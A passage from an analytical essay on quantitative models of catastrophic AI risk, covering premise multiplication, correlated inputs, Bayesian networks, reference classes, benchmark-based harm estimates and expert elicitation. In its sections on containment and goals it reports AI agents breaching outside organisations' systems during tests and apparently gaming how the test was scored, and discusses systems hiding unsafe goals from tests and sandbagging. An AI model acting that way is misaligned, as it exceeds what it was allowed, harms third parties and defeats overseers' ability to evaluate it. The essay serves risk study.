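The method works better on the problem it came from, the Fermi paradox, which is the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there should apparently be many. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied it to that problem in 2018. The essay quotes Scott Alexander's illustration, in which a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but finding none would be no surprise. Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that the number is below one, which does rise as the inputs become more uncertain. The probability of an AI catastrophe is an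 average over possible worlds, so it doesn't rise in this way.

#### What a low-risk world is

Another problem with the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is that people can give the same survey answer for different reasons. Suppose two people put the risk at 50%. One thinks it will depend on something like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk, and can't tell which. Only the second person believes in low-risk and high-risk worlds, but a survey that asks for a single number would record the same answer from both.

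Froolow's distribution shows how much people disagree, and he treats each mixture of their opinions as a possible world. The 51% means that in about half of all randomly assembled sets of answers, the answers multiply to less than 3%. To read it as a statement about the world, we would need to know how the safe worlds differ from the dangerous ones, such as in how hard alignment is, and what people could still change in each.

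The low results also depend heavily on a few respondents. When Froolow removed the most extreme answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### When the inputs move together

Picking each answer separately assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose two premises each have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. If they vary independently, the average product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If they always move together, half the products are 0.01 and half are 0.81, and the average is 0.41. The general rule is

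average of XY = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y,

where the covariance measures how far the two move together. Here it is 0.16. If one premise were always high when the other was low, it would be −0.16 and the average product would be 0.09.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* calls the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs. Froolow later tested this by multiplying each person's own six answers instead of mixing them with other people's. The arithmetic mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.65% after mixing. Some of the difference may come from questions people left blank, but the most likely explanation is that people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others.

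Whether mixing the answers is a mistake depends on why they are correlated. If pessimists think that alignment is hard and that this makes several premises more likely, the correlation is part of their view, and mixing destroys it. If they are pessimistic by temperament and give high answers to everything, mixing may cancel out some of the error. The survey data don't show which explanation is right. Reporting both figures would at least show how much the result depends on the choice.

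Estimates can share errors even when the premises are conditional on each other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides a cyberattack into steps that must all succeed, and asks experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before, so nobody has to estimate what would happen after a failed step. But an expert who overrates AI's hacking ability will probably overestimate every step. The conditional probabilities account for how the steps depend on each other, but drawing each estimate independently leaves out the correlation between their errors.

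Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. The assumption is practical because without it, each pair of inputs needs an estimate of how closely the two move together. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45. Few experts could make even one of these estimates, such as how much learning that alignment is harder than expected should change their view of another input.

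The error can be large even when the inputs are only weakly correlated. Suppose a chain has ten inputs, each equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9.

| How the ten inputs vary | Average product |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% |
| A shared cause gives every pair a correlation of 0.25 | 5.7% |
| All together | 17.5% |

A correlation of 0.25 doubles the risk here, even though it is fairly weak (a correlation of 1 would mean that two inputs always moved together) and many analysts would ignore it. A modeller who can't estimate 45 correlations can run the model twice, once with all the inputs independent and once with all of them moving together, and report both results.

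### The MTAIR model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) turned Carlsmith's argument into a model that people can run in a web browser. Its builders used Analytica, a commercial program that displays a model as an influence diagram, and published the model with about 150 components. It has three main parts:

- **The world model** contains Carlsmith's six premises.
- **The outside view** contains broader reasons to believe or doubt such an argument. They include the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe and the way humans, as a more intelligent species, displaced other animals.
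- **The combining module** merges the first two parts into one estimate.

A user chooses a time horizon, then sets a probability for each premise with a slider. The model multiplies these probabilities and shows the running product after each premise. The user can also load the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers, separately or in any combination, and give more weight to the reviewers they trust. For the outside view, the user reads the arguments and rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly they support expecting a catastrophe.

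Finally, the user decides how much weight to give the world model relative to the outside view. If the world model gives 5%, the outside view gives 1%, and the user weights them three to one, a simple weighted average is 4%. The model outputs a probability for each view and for the two combined.

The arguments in the outside view affect the result only through the user's judgement. They appear in the diagram as boxes without numbers, joined by dashed arrows that are not used in the calculation. The diagram clearly shows which considerations users were meant to take into account, but two users can read the same boxes and enter very different numbers, and nothing in the model shows which of them reasoned better.

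#### Adding doubt to the inputs

The builders also let users turn each point estimate into a distribution as wide as the disagreement among the reviewers. They call this "meta-uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about one's own degree of belief. The idea is odd, because a degree of belief already expresses uncertainty, but it can indicate how much someone would expect to change their mind after learning more.

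The model's builders started from Carlsmith's figures and gradually widened all six distributions. The median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. (It fell very slightly because they held each input's median constant, rather than its mean.) Froolow found the same effect, and the builders concluded that the fall in risk is an illusion.

If the argument is reversed, so that six things must all go right for humanity to survive, widening the distributions lowers the median chance of survival, and more uncertainty seems to raise the risk. With the numbers from the first table, the mean risk would be 95.3% and the median 98%. Since more uncertainty seems to lower the risk in the original version, the change in the median can't be a reason for either optimism or pessimism.

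The model cannot represent links between the inputs. In one run, its distribution implied that half of experts would put the risk below 1%, but the middle two of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave overall estimates of 2% and 3.5%. One probable reason for the gap is that the model, like Froolow's simulation, mixes different people's answers.

#### What the discussants criticised

At a workshop on the model, research fellows worked through several stories of AI takeover and found that some didn't fit the model's structure. The premise about a trillion dollars of damage fit poorly with stories where AI gains control quietly through manipulation, or where people willingly hand it power. The fellows also asked whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

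The discussants' most important criticism concerned the premise about alignment difficulty. Even if alignment is hard, careful developers may build some aligned systems while reckless ones build misaligned systems. Anyone estimating the later premises must therefore average over very different situations, such as one where aligned AI helps with defence, one where early accidents have already provoked a strong response, and one where a misaligned system takes over before anyone can react. Several discussants wanted to split the premise into how likely people are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also wanted the model to show how detecting misalignment would affect the decision to deploy.

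The discussants all agreed that "advanced capability" was too vague, and suggested replacing it with measurable skills, such as hacking or producing propaganda. The order in which these skills appear may also matter. A system that understands its situation before it can plan well might make clumsy attempts at manipulation, which would serve as a warning.

They also recommended giving the outside view as much weight as the world model, which is more than the builders gave it by default. In the example above, this would lower the combined estimate from 4% to 3%.

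These criticisms show a limit of the sliders. Someone who thinks a premise merges three situations needs a model with more nodes, because they can't express that objection by moving the premise's slider or replacing it with a wide distribution.

### What a Bayesian network adds

A Bayesian network avoids estimating correlations by giving a shared cause its own node. In the example with two premises, the shared cause might be whether alignment is hard or easy, with equal probability. Each premise has a probability of 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy, so the network gives the correct probability of 0.41 that both are true.

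It can also pass evidence from one part of the model to another. Suppose tests have a 60% chance of finding deceptive behaviour if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. If the tests found deceptive behaviour, the probability that alignment is hard would rise from 50% to 75%. Both premises would then become more likely, and the total would rise to 0.61. In a simulation with separate inputs, the analyst would have to notice that the result affects both premises and change each by hand.

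*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks for modelling AI-enabled cyberattacks, partly because they can combine expert opinion with data. An analyst can treat an expert's opinion as equivalent to a number of past cases. For example, suppose an expert estimates a 10% chance that an attack succeeds, and the analyst decides to give this opinion the weight of 20 cases. It then counts as 2 successes in 20. If the attack succeeds in 3 out of 10 real tests, the combined estimate is 5 in 30, or 17%.

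They also argue that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs historical data, whereas Bayesian networks can work with very little. This overstates the difference. Froolow ran a simulation using only opinions as inputs, and a network filled with opinions is no better supported by evidence than that simulation. Analysts can also combine the methods by sampling a network's probabilities from distributions. A network's real advantage is that it shows which quantities depend on each other.

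Those arrows are guesses, and Touzet and colleagues call the causal structure a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully. If a developer's carelessness is the most important hidden cause, but the analyst has included only the difficulty of alignment, the network will still treat some linked inputs as independent.

A node requires a probability for each combination of its causes, so the number of probabilities doubles with every yes-or-no cause added. Three causes require eight probabilities, and ten require 1,024. Modellers can keep this number small by giving each node only a few causes, but they then have to decide in advance which links to ignore.

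Feedback is even harder to model, because a network's calculations start at nodes that no arrow enters and work forwards. An event therefore can't be one of its own causes. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues consider standard networks less suitable for systems that keep reacting to each other, as when AI incidents lead to regulation that reduces the number of incidents.

Copying the network for each year avoids this problem but requires many more probabilities. If ten yes-or-no variables each depend on all ten from the year before, the copies need 10,240 probabilities, even if these stay the same every year. The periods also have to be shorter than the events they describe, so yearly copies would miss the feedback in a takeoff that lasted a few weeks.

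## Finding evidence for the inputs

Anyone using a model of ASI risk has to estimate when people could build ASI, how fast it would take off, whether containment would hold, whether its goals would be safe, and whether society could recover from a failure. There is some evidence for each estimate, but all of it comes from weaker AI systems or from events that only partly resemble an ASI catastrophe.

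### Reference classes

An insurer prices a new driver's policy by looking at how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are a reference class, past cases similar enough to a new one that the frequency of an outcome among them can guide an estimate of its probability. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for AGI with superhuman abilities. The table gives the resulting chances of human extinction over fifty years.

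| Reference class | Cases counted | Weighted mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Large animals after humans arrived, island birds after mammals arrived | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | None has caused human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Product defects | Recalled cars and meat, withdrawn drugs | 2.3% | Near 0–58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
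| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

The mean for new species is about 1,200 times the mean for known threats. Freitas-Groff gives the new-species class the most weight and gets an overall arithmetic mean of 3.75%. The geometric mean is 0.03%, but the arithmetic mean is the one to use for betting, as with Froolow's simulated respondents.

The answer also varies widely within a class. About half of all species of large animals died out in the millennia after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant case, that suggests a 50% chance for us. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has caused an extinction, so the average per ape species is about 6%. Averaged over some 450 primate species, it is 0.1%. To choose between these figures, we would have to know whether an ASI would affect us as humans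 affected the mammoth or as gibbons affect the species around them, which is most of what we wanted to find out.

The class of inventions has a different problem, because the event has never occurred in it. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives an estimate of

0.5 / (n + 1)

after n inventions without an extinction. If we count 81 threatening inventions, the estimate is 0.6%. If we group them into seven categories, it is about 6%. Another common prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, would give 1.2% and 11%. The clean record also rules out surprisingly little. If each invention had a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, there would still be a 1% chance of surviving all 81.

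Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's current resources a superhuman AI would control, based partly on the share of wealth and spending that governments and companies control now. The estimates run from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. Freitas-Groff expects the existential risk to be higher than the extinction figures, since people could lose power permanently without dying, but lower than the takeover figures, since an AI could control a great deal without making humanity worse off.

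The summary presents these numbers as probabilities by 2070, but the method counts fifty years from the arrival of superhuman AI, so they are conditional on somebody building it. At least two of the averages are also impossible. The mean for AI's future share of the economy is 30.5%, which is below the lowest estimate in that class (34.3%), and the geometric mean for AI incidents is higher than the highest estimate. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough.

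#### The reference-class problem

Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class to use. Critics say that arguments over base rates therefore turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In the case of AI, the people who worry most are presumably relying heavily on what humans did to other animals.

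That is a fair defence of collecting the classes, but it doesn't help much with choosing one. An insurer can check whether age or postcode better predicted last year's crashes, while nobody can make a similar check for ASI.

An analyst can also count the same evidence twice. For example, they might give a high probability to an ASI gaining power because humans came to dominate other animals, then use the species class as an independent check on the total. The total and the check would agree partly because both rely on the same evidence.

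### When ASI might arrive

Capability trends are the best evidence on timing. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period from 2019.

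Suppose a modeller wants to estimate when AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from a horizon of 16 hours takes seven more doublings, which would take 1.7 years at the faster rate and about four years at the slower rate. The choice of trend line affects the date much more than measurement error does. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%, but at the faster rate that moves the date by only about a month.

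In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A modeller can therefore no longer tell from METR's measurements whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they wouldn't extend the scale to ASI, because a task that no person can do has no human completion time. The trend is reasonable evidence about when AI might match people at long projects. The further step to a system significantly better than people at everything requires another argument.

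### How fast a takeoff would be

Recursive self-improvement depends on AI doing AI research, and developers have begun to measure how much of that research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised.

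A simple calculation shows how little a share like this implies about speed. If AI did a fraction f of the existing work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. With 26% automated, that is 1.35 times. With 90% it is ten times, and with 99% a hundred. Most of the acceleration comes from the last few percent, which may include the work that is hardest to automate, such as deciding what to study or waiting for experiments to finish on a limited supply of chips. (AI might also do useful research that nobody would otherwise have done, which the formula ignores.)

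The rapid rise from 1% to 26% is evidence that AI can enter the loop and a reason to raise the probability that takeoff is possible, but it provides little evidence about whether a takeoff would be soft or hard.

### Whether containment holds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. The same month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

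These incidents are useful because containment failures are better evidence about stronger systems than containment successes are. If an agent much weaker than an ASI can get past a set of restrictions, an ASI presumably could too, but we learn little about what an ASI would do when a weaker agent stays contained. After an incident, an analyst should therefore raise the probability that containment fails for developers who work in a similar way, and should not lower it by much after a year without incidents.

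It's harder to say how far to raise it. To turn the incidents into a rate, we would need to know how many similar tests passed without trouble. Even a low rate per test could add up to a high total risk. If each test had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 independent tests would be 63%.

Reaching an outside system also falls far short of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and people did find and stop these agents. In ASI-PATH, the incidents are mostly relevant to the escape node and provide little evidence about whether anyone could stop an ASI afterwards. Developers who believed they had built an ASI might confine it more carefully than they confine an agent in a routine test, although careful people also misconfigure systems.

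### Whether the goals are safe

The July incident is weaker evidence about goals. METR investigated the agents' reasoning and concluded that their main goal seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. That fits specification gaming better than power-seeking. It also means that a system can do serious harm while pursuing a fairly dull objective, as Omohundro's chess-playing AI was meant to illustrate.

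Most other evidence comes from testing how systems behave, and its value depends on whether an unsafe system would hide its goals. Suppose we begin with a 50% probability that a system's goals are unsafe, and a safe system passes the test 99% of the time. If an unsafe system doesn't hide its goals and passes 20% of the time, a pass lowers our probability to 17%. If it can recognise the test and passes as often as a safe system, a pass leaves our probability at 50%.

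An ASI would presumably be able to recognise tests, so behavioural evidence is weakest for the systems that matter most. Murray and colleagues add that if a system deliberately underperforms on ability tests ("sandbagging"), or testers fail to draw out its full abilities, every input that depends on the scores will be too low at once. They expect the probability of this to matter more than any other parameter once modellers include it.

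### Whether society recovers

People have recovered from many disasters, including wars and plagues. Unlike those disasters, an ASI with unsafe goals might adapt to prevent the survivors from rebuilding. This is a reason to give past recoveries less weight when estimating the recovery input than an analyst of asteroid impacts would.

Some animal species, such as the American bison, have recovered after people nearly wiped them out. The bison recovered largely because people decided to protect it. If that is the closest precedent, humanity's chance of recovery depends mostly on the ASI's goals, so the modeller shouldn't treat the two inputs as independent.

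We have better evidence about how people respond to smaller accidents. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. This supports Carlsmith's hope that warnings will lead developers to react. It doesn't show whether people would regain control after losing it, because OpenAI still had control of the systems it paused.

### From a benchmark score to expected harm

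Everything so far leaves the analyst to decide informally how much a measurement should move a probability. SaferAI, the organisation where Murray and colleagues developed their method, tries to make that step explicit. The procedure, published in December 2025, has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method of attack, which can give 560 combinations, and modelled nine.
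2. **Break each scenario into factors.** For cyberattacks these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. **Estimate the baseline**, using past incidents from before AI gave attackers much help.
4. **Choose indicators.** These are measurements of AI systems, usually benchmark scores, that bear on each factor.
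5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts judge what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. **Combine the estimates** in a Monte Carlo simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this to ransomware groups that attack small businesses. In the baseline, ten groups make 200 attempts each per year, 6.4% succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives $102 million a year, or about $10 million per group.

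#### One factor, step by step

The number of groups attempting an attack is one input for which the researchers converted a test score into a sum of money. They linked this number to BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Its tasks resemble the opening steps of an attack, and the researchers expected more groups to try if those steps became easier.

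They then picked five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they asked how many groups there would be if that were the hardest task an AI could reliably do. An expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true number lies in that range.

The next step fits a distribution to those answers. For quantities such as this one, it is a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

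(a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose an expert's fitted values are 5, 12 and 60 groups. The mean is 18.8, well above the best guess of 12, because the high value is much further from the best guess than the low value is. If the other factors stayed at their baseline values, the expected damage would be about $193 million a year, compared with $123 million using only the best guess.

All the factors vary in the full model. The simulation draws every value in a run from the same expert, which preserves some of the correlation that Froolow lost by mixing values from different experts. The results below come from AI systems role-playing as experts.

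| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, with the best AI of late 2025 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 57.8 |
| Groups, with an AI that solves the hardest tasks | 5.1 | 17.7 | 63.9 |
| Annual damage, with the best AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Annual damage, with an AI that solves the hardest tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

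The $103 million is not directly comparable with the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. When the researchers compared means, they found an increase from AI. Nine human experts who worked on the same scenario expected much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The link between benchmark and factor is the weakest part. The researchers tied the size of ransom payments to a benchmark partly about cryptography, though they acknowledge that payments probably don't depend much on either of their benchmarks. They also left out how defenders would respond. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right because the top of the range for present-day AI is about 200 times the bottom.

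### What carries over to ASI

Some of the six steps would need little change for ASI, but others depend on a historical record.

| Step | For cybercrime | For ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Favour attacks that are already common | Works only without that filter |
| Break into factors | Attackers, attempts, success, damage | Works with different factors |
| Estimate the baseline | Past attacks | Fails, because there are none |
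| Choose indicators | Unsolved benchmark tasks | Works up to about human level |
| Estimate the effect of AI | Experts adjust a known rate | Experts must supply the whole rate |
| Combine the estimates | Monte Carlo simulation | Works unchanged |

The cyber formula multiplies its factors to get the expected number of successes a year. This makes sense for ransomware, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so for ASI we want the probability of at least one success. Suppose three ASIs each make two attempts a year to seize power, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The formula gives 0.6 expected successes a year. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

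Every ASI scenario lacks a baseline, and so do some cyberattack scenarios. The SaferAI researchers give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this now, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying them by any factor still gives zero. Modellers have to choose absolute values instead, which the researchers call a different modelling problem from estimating a relative change.

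The indicators fail more gradually. An AI that can only just complete the hardest task on a benchmark gets the same score as an ASI, so a model based on that benchmark would assign both the same risk. Adding harder tasks would help for a while, but the other cyber benchmark, Cybench, ranks its tasks by how quickly the fastest human team solved them, a measure with the same limit as METR's time horizons.

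*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) accepts that early estimates for unprecedented risks, including loss of control, will have to rely heavily on experts. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert judgement for reactors. This precedent gives the procedure some support, but experts on ASI would have much less evidence than reactor experts, who can consult decades of records on pumps, valves and near misses.

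### Bands instead of points

Another way to deal with thin evidence is to ask for less precision. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Neural networks don't divide into parts with known failure rates. The researchers, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), therefore changed the method in three ways:

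- **Finding hazards.** Assessors work through a list of a system's aspects, including its capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, so that they don't consider only the best-known dangers.
- **Tracing pathways.** They follow each hazard forwards to its effects on society, and work backwards from harms to possible causes.
- **Managing uncertainty.** They divide scenarios into smaller parts, compare them with reference examples, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

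Assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, roughly a factor of ten wide, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is

P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused).

For a rogue ASI, the middle term would have to be the probability that the system itself acts harmfully.

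Giving a band is more honest than giving a single number when nobody can defend the difference between 2% and 5%. But multiplying bands produces a wider band. If the three terms lie in the bands 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%, the product could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%. An assessor who wants a result that fits in one band has to judge the whole scenario directly or find better evidence for the terms.

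Much of the CARMA method can be applied to ASI, since searching for hazards and recording assumptions don't require past catastrophes. The severity scale is no longer needed, but choosing a likelihood band is still a problem because the assessor needs a reason to prefer one band over its neighbours. Freitas-Groff's class averages range from 0.005% to 6.7%, which would span four bands, each a factor of ten wide. Unless the assessor can rule out some of those classes, the report card should show all four bands.

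## Asking experts for probabilities

When the evidence for an input runs out, the modeller has to rely on somebody's judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people chosen for their knowledge. Organisers differ in the details, but most follow steps like these:

1. **Choose the experts.** Estimating whether an ASI would escape confinement takes knowledge of computer security as well as AI. Organisers should record who declined, because people who agree to spend weeks on AI catastrophe may be unusually worried about it.
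2. **Define the question**, including the outcome, the conditions and the date.
3. **Train the experts and test their calibration.** They answer practice questions with known answers and see how often they were wrong. Many people discover that their ranges are too narrow.
4. **Ask each expert separately**, before any discussion, so that the most senior person doesn't influence everyone else's first answer.
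5. **Let them exchange reasons.**
6. **Ask again**, in private. Experts are free to keep their first answer.
7. **Combine the answers**, or report them separately if a combined figure would mislead.

When experts exchange their reasons, they may discover that they interpreted the question differently. Suppose two experts give 5% and 60% for "containment fails". If the first has in mind an AI that takes over the company's servers for good, and the second an AI that sends one unauthorised message, they may not disagree. The organiser should then define the question more precisely, because the average of the two answers isn't the probability of either event.

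### The Delphi technique

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire without having to meet, a coordinator sends everyone the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. This continues for a set number of rounds or until people stop changing their answers. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend the technique to companies that aim to build AGI, partly because it combines many viewpoints and allows anonymous participation. Anonymity could matter a good deal there, because an employee who gave a 30% chance of catastrophe in a meeting would be criticising the company's main project in front of colleagues.

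Researchers at MIT ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed cost-effective mitigation, their estimates fell for all 24 risks, but five stayed above 10%. Getting both figures is useful because an influence diagram uses the difference between them to represent a decision.

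However, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a modeller can't use these answers as estimates of existential risk.

Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Some experts move towards the middle because someone else made a good point, and others because they dislike being outliers. An organiser can get some idea of which happened by asking experts who change their answers to explain why.

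Koessler and Schuett also encourage companies to try cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how likely each event is and how the events are correlated. This could supply the correlations missing from Froolow's simulation and the MTAIR model, at least for a model with few inputs.

### Weighting experts by their performance

Delphi studies usually give every expert equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers are known to the organiser but not to the experts. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, and for a well-calibrated expert the true answer should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

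Call these expected shares pᵢ, and the shares an expert actually gets sᵢ. The mismatch between them is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. With N questions, Cooke estimates this probability by comparing 2ND with a standard distribution for chance mismatches, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows three invented experts who each answer 20 questions.

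| | Below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Expert C is overconfident, since half of the true answers fall outside a range that should contain 90% of them. The method multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so nobody can get a large weight by giving ranges wide enough to contain almost any answer. If B and C give equally narrow ranges, B gets more than 4,000 times C's weight. The method can also drop experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. In practice, a panel's combined answer may come almost entirely from one or two experts.

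#### Calibration questions for ASI

For a nuclear plant, an organiser can ask experts about the failure rates of similar valves, but nobody has records of anything similar to an ASI. For an ASI, the organiser could instead ask how quickly AI systems improved on some test, how often past security measures failed, or how long earlier technologies took to spread. But an expert who follows AI benchmarks closely may have no special insight into whether an ASI would have safe goals.

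The choice of questions could also determine which experts get the most weight. Questions about AI progress since 2020 would probably favour people who expected rapid change, while questions about past predictions of technological disaster would favour people who doubted those predictions. Each group could reasonably object to questions that favour the other.

Small probabilities are also hard to check. Suppose an expert gives 1% to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 3%. The expert has understated the risk by a factor of three, but there is a 19% chance that at most one of the events happens, which would make the expert look well calibrated. Cooke's questions avoid this problem by asking about quantities instead of events, but they test whether an expert's ranges are wide enough, which is a different skill from telling a 1% risk from a 3% one.

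### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts and then held discussions in teams that eventually mixed superforecasters with experts.

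Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for a correct prediction about 2100. As FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains, the organisers therefore offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. They are testing whether skill at predicting others' forecasts, which they call intersubjective accuracy, is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

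| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The figures in the last row come from AI experts. Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and by a larger factor over shorter periods. AI experts gave AI-caused extinction a 0.02% chance by 2030, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For 2050, the experts' 1.1% was 37 times the superforecasters' 0.03%, and for 2100 the experts' figure was eight times the superforecasters'.

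The medians also don't show how widely estimates varied within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest.

#### Why so few people changed their minds

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them all to the same good predictions. But few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

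Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence neutrally. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome would be known too late to embarrass them. They found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

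The format may be part of the reason. In comments on FRI's announcement, several participants said that the discussion took place in written threads, where a reply could take more than a week. One had forgotten the arguments by the time the feedback arrived. These are only a few recollections, but they suggest that the tournament was a weaker test of debate than its four months of discussion would imply.

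The experts may not represent their fields well. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear war. Froolow's survey left open whether people who give high answers throughout share a view about alignment or are just pessimistic. A view about alignment wouldn't explain why the same people are also more worried about nuclear war, so temperament probably accounts for some of the correlation.

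Participants with high intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only slight evidence that the lower estimates are right, because someone can understand other forecasters well without understanding AI. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This gives no strong reason to weight either group more heavily.

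All these forecasts are now historical. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The newer panel

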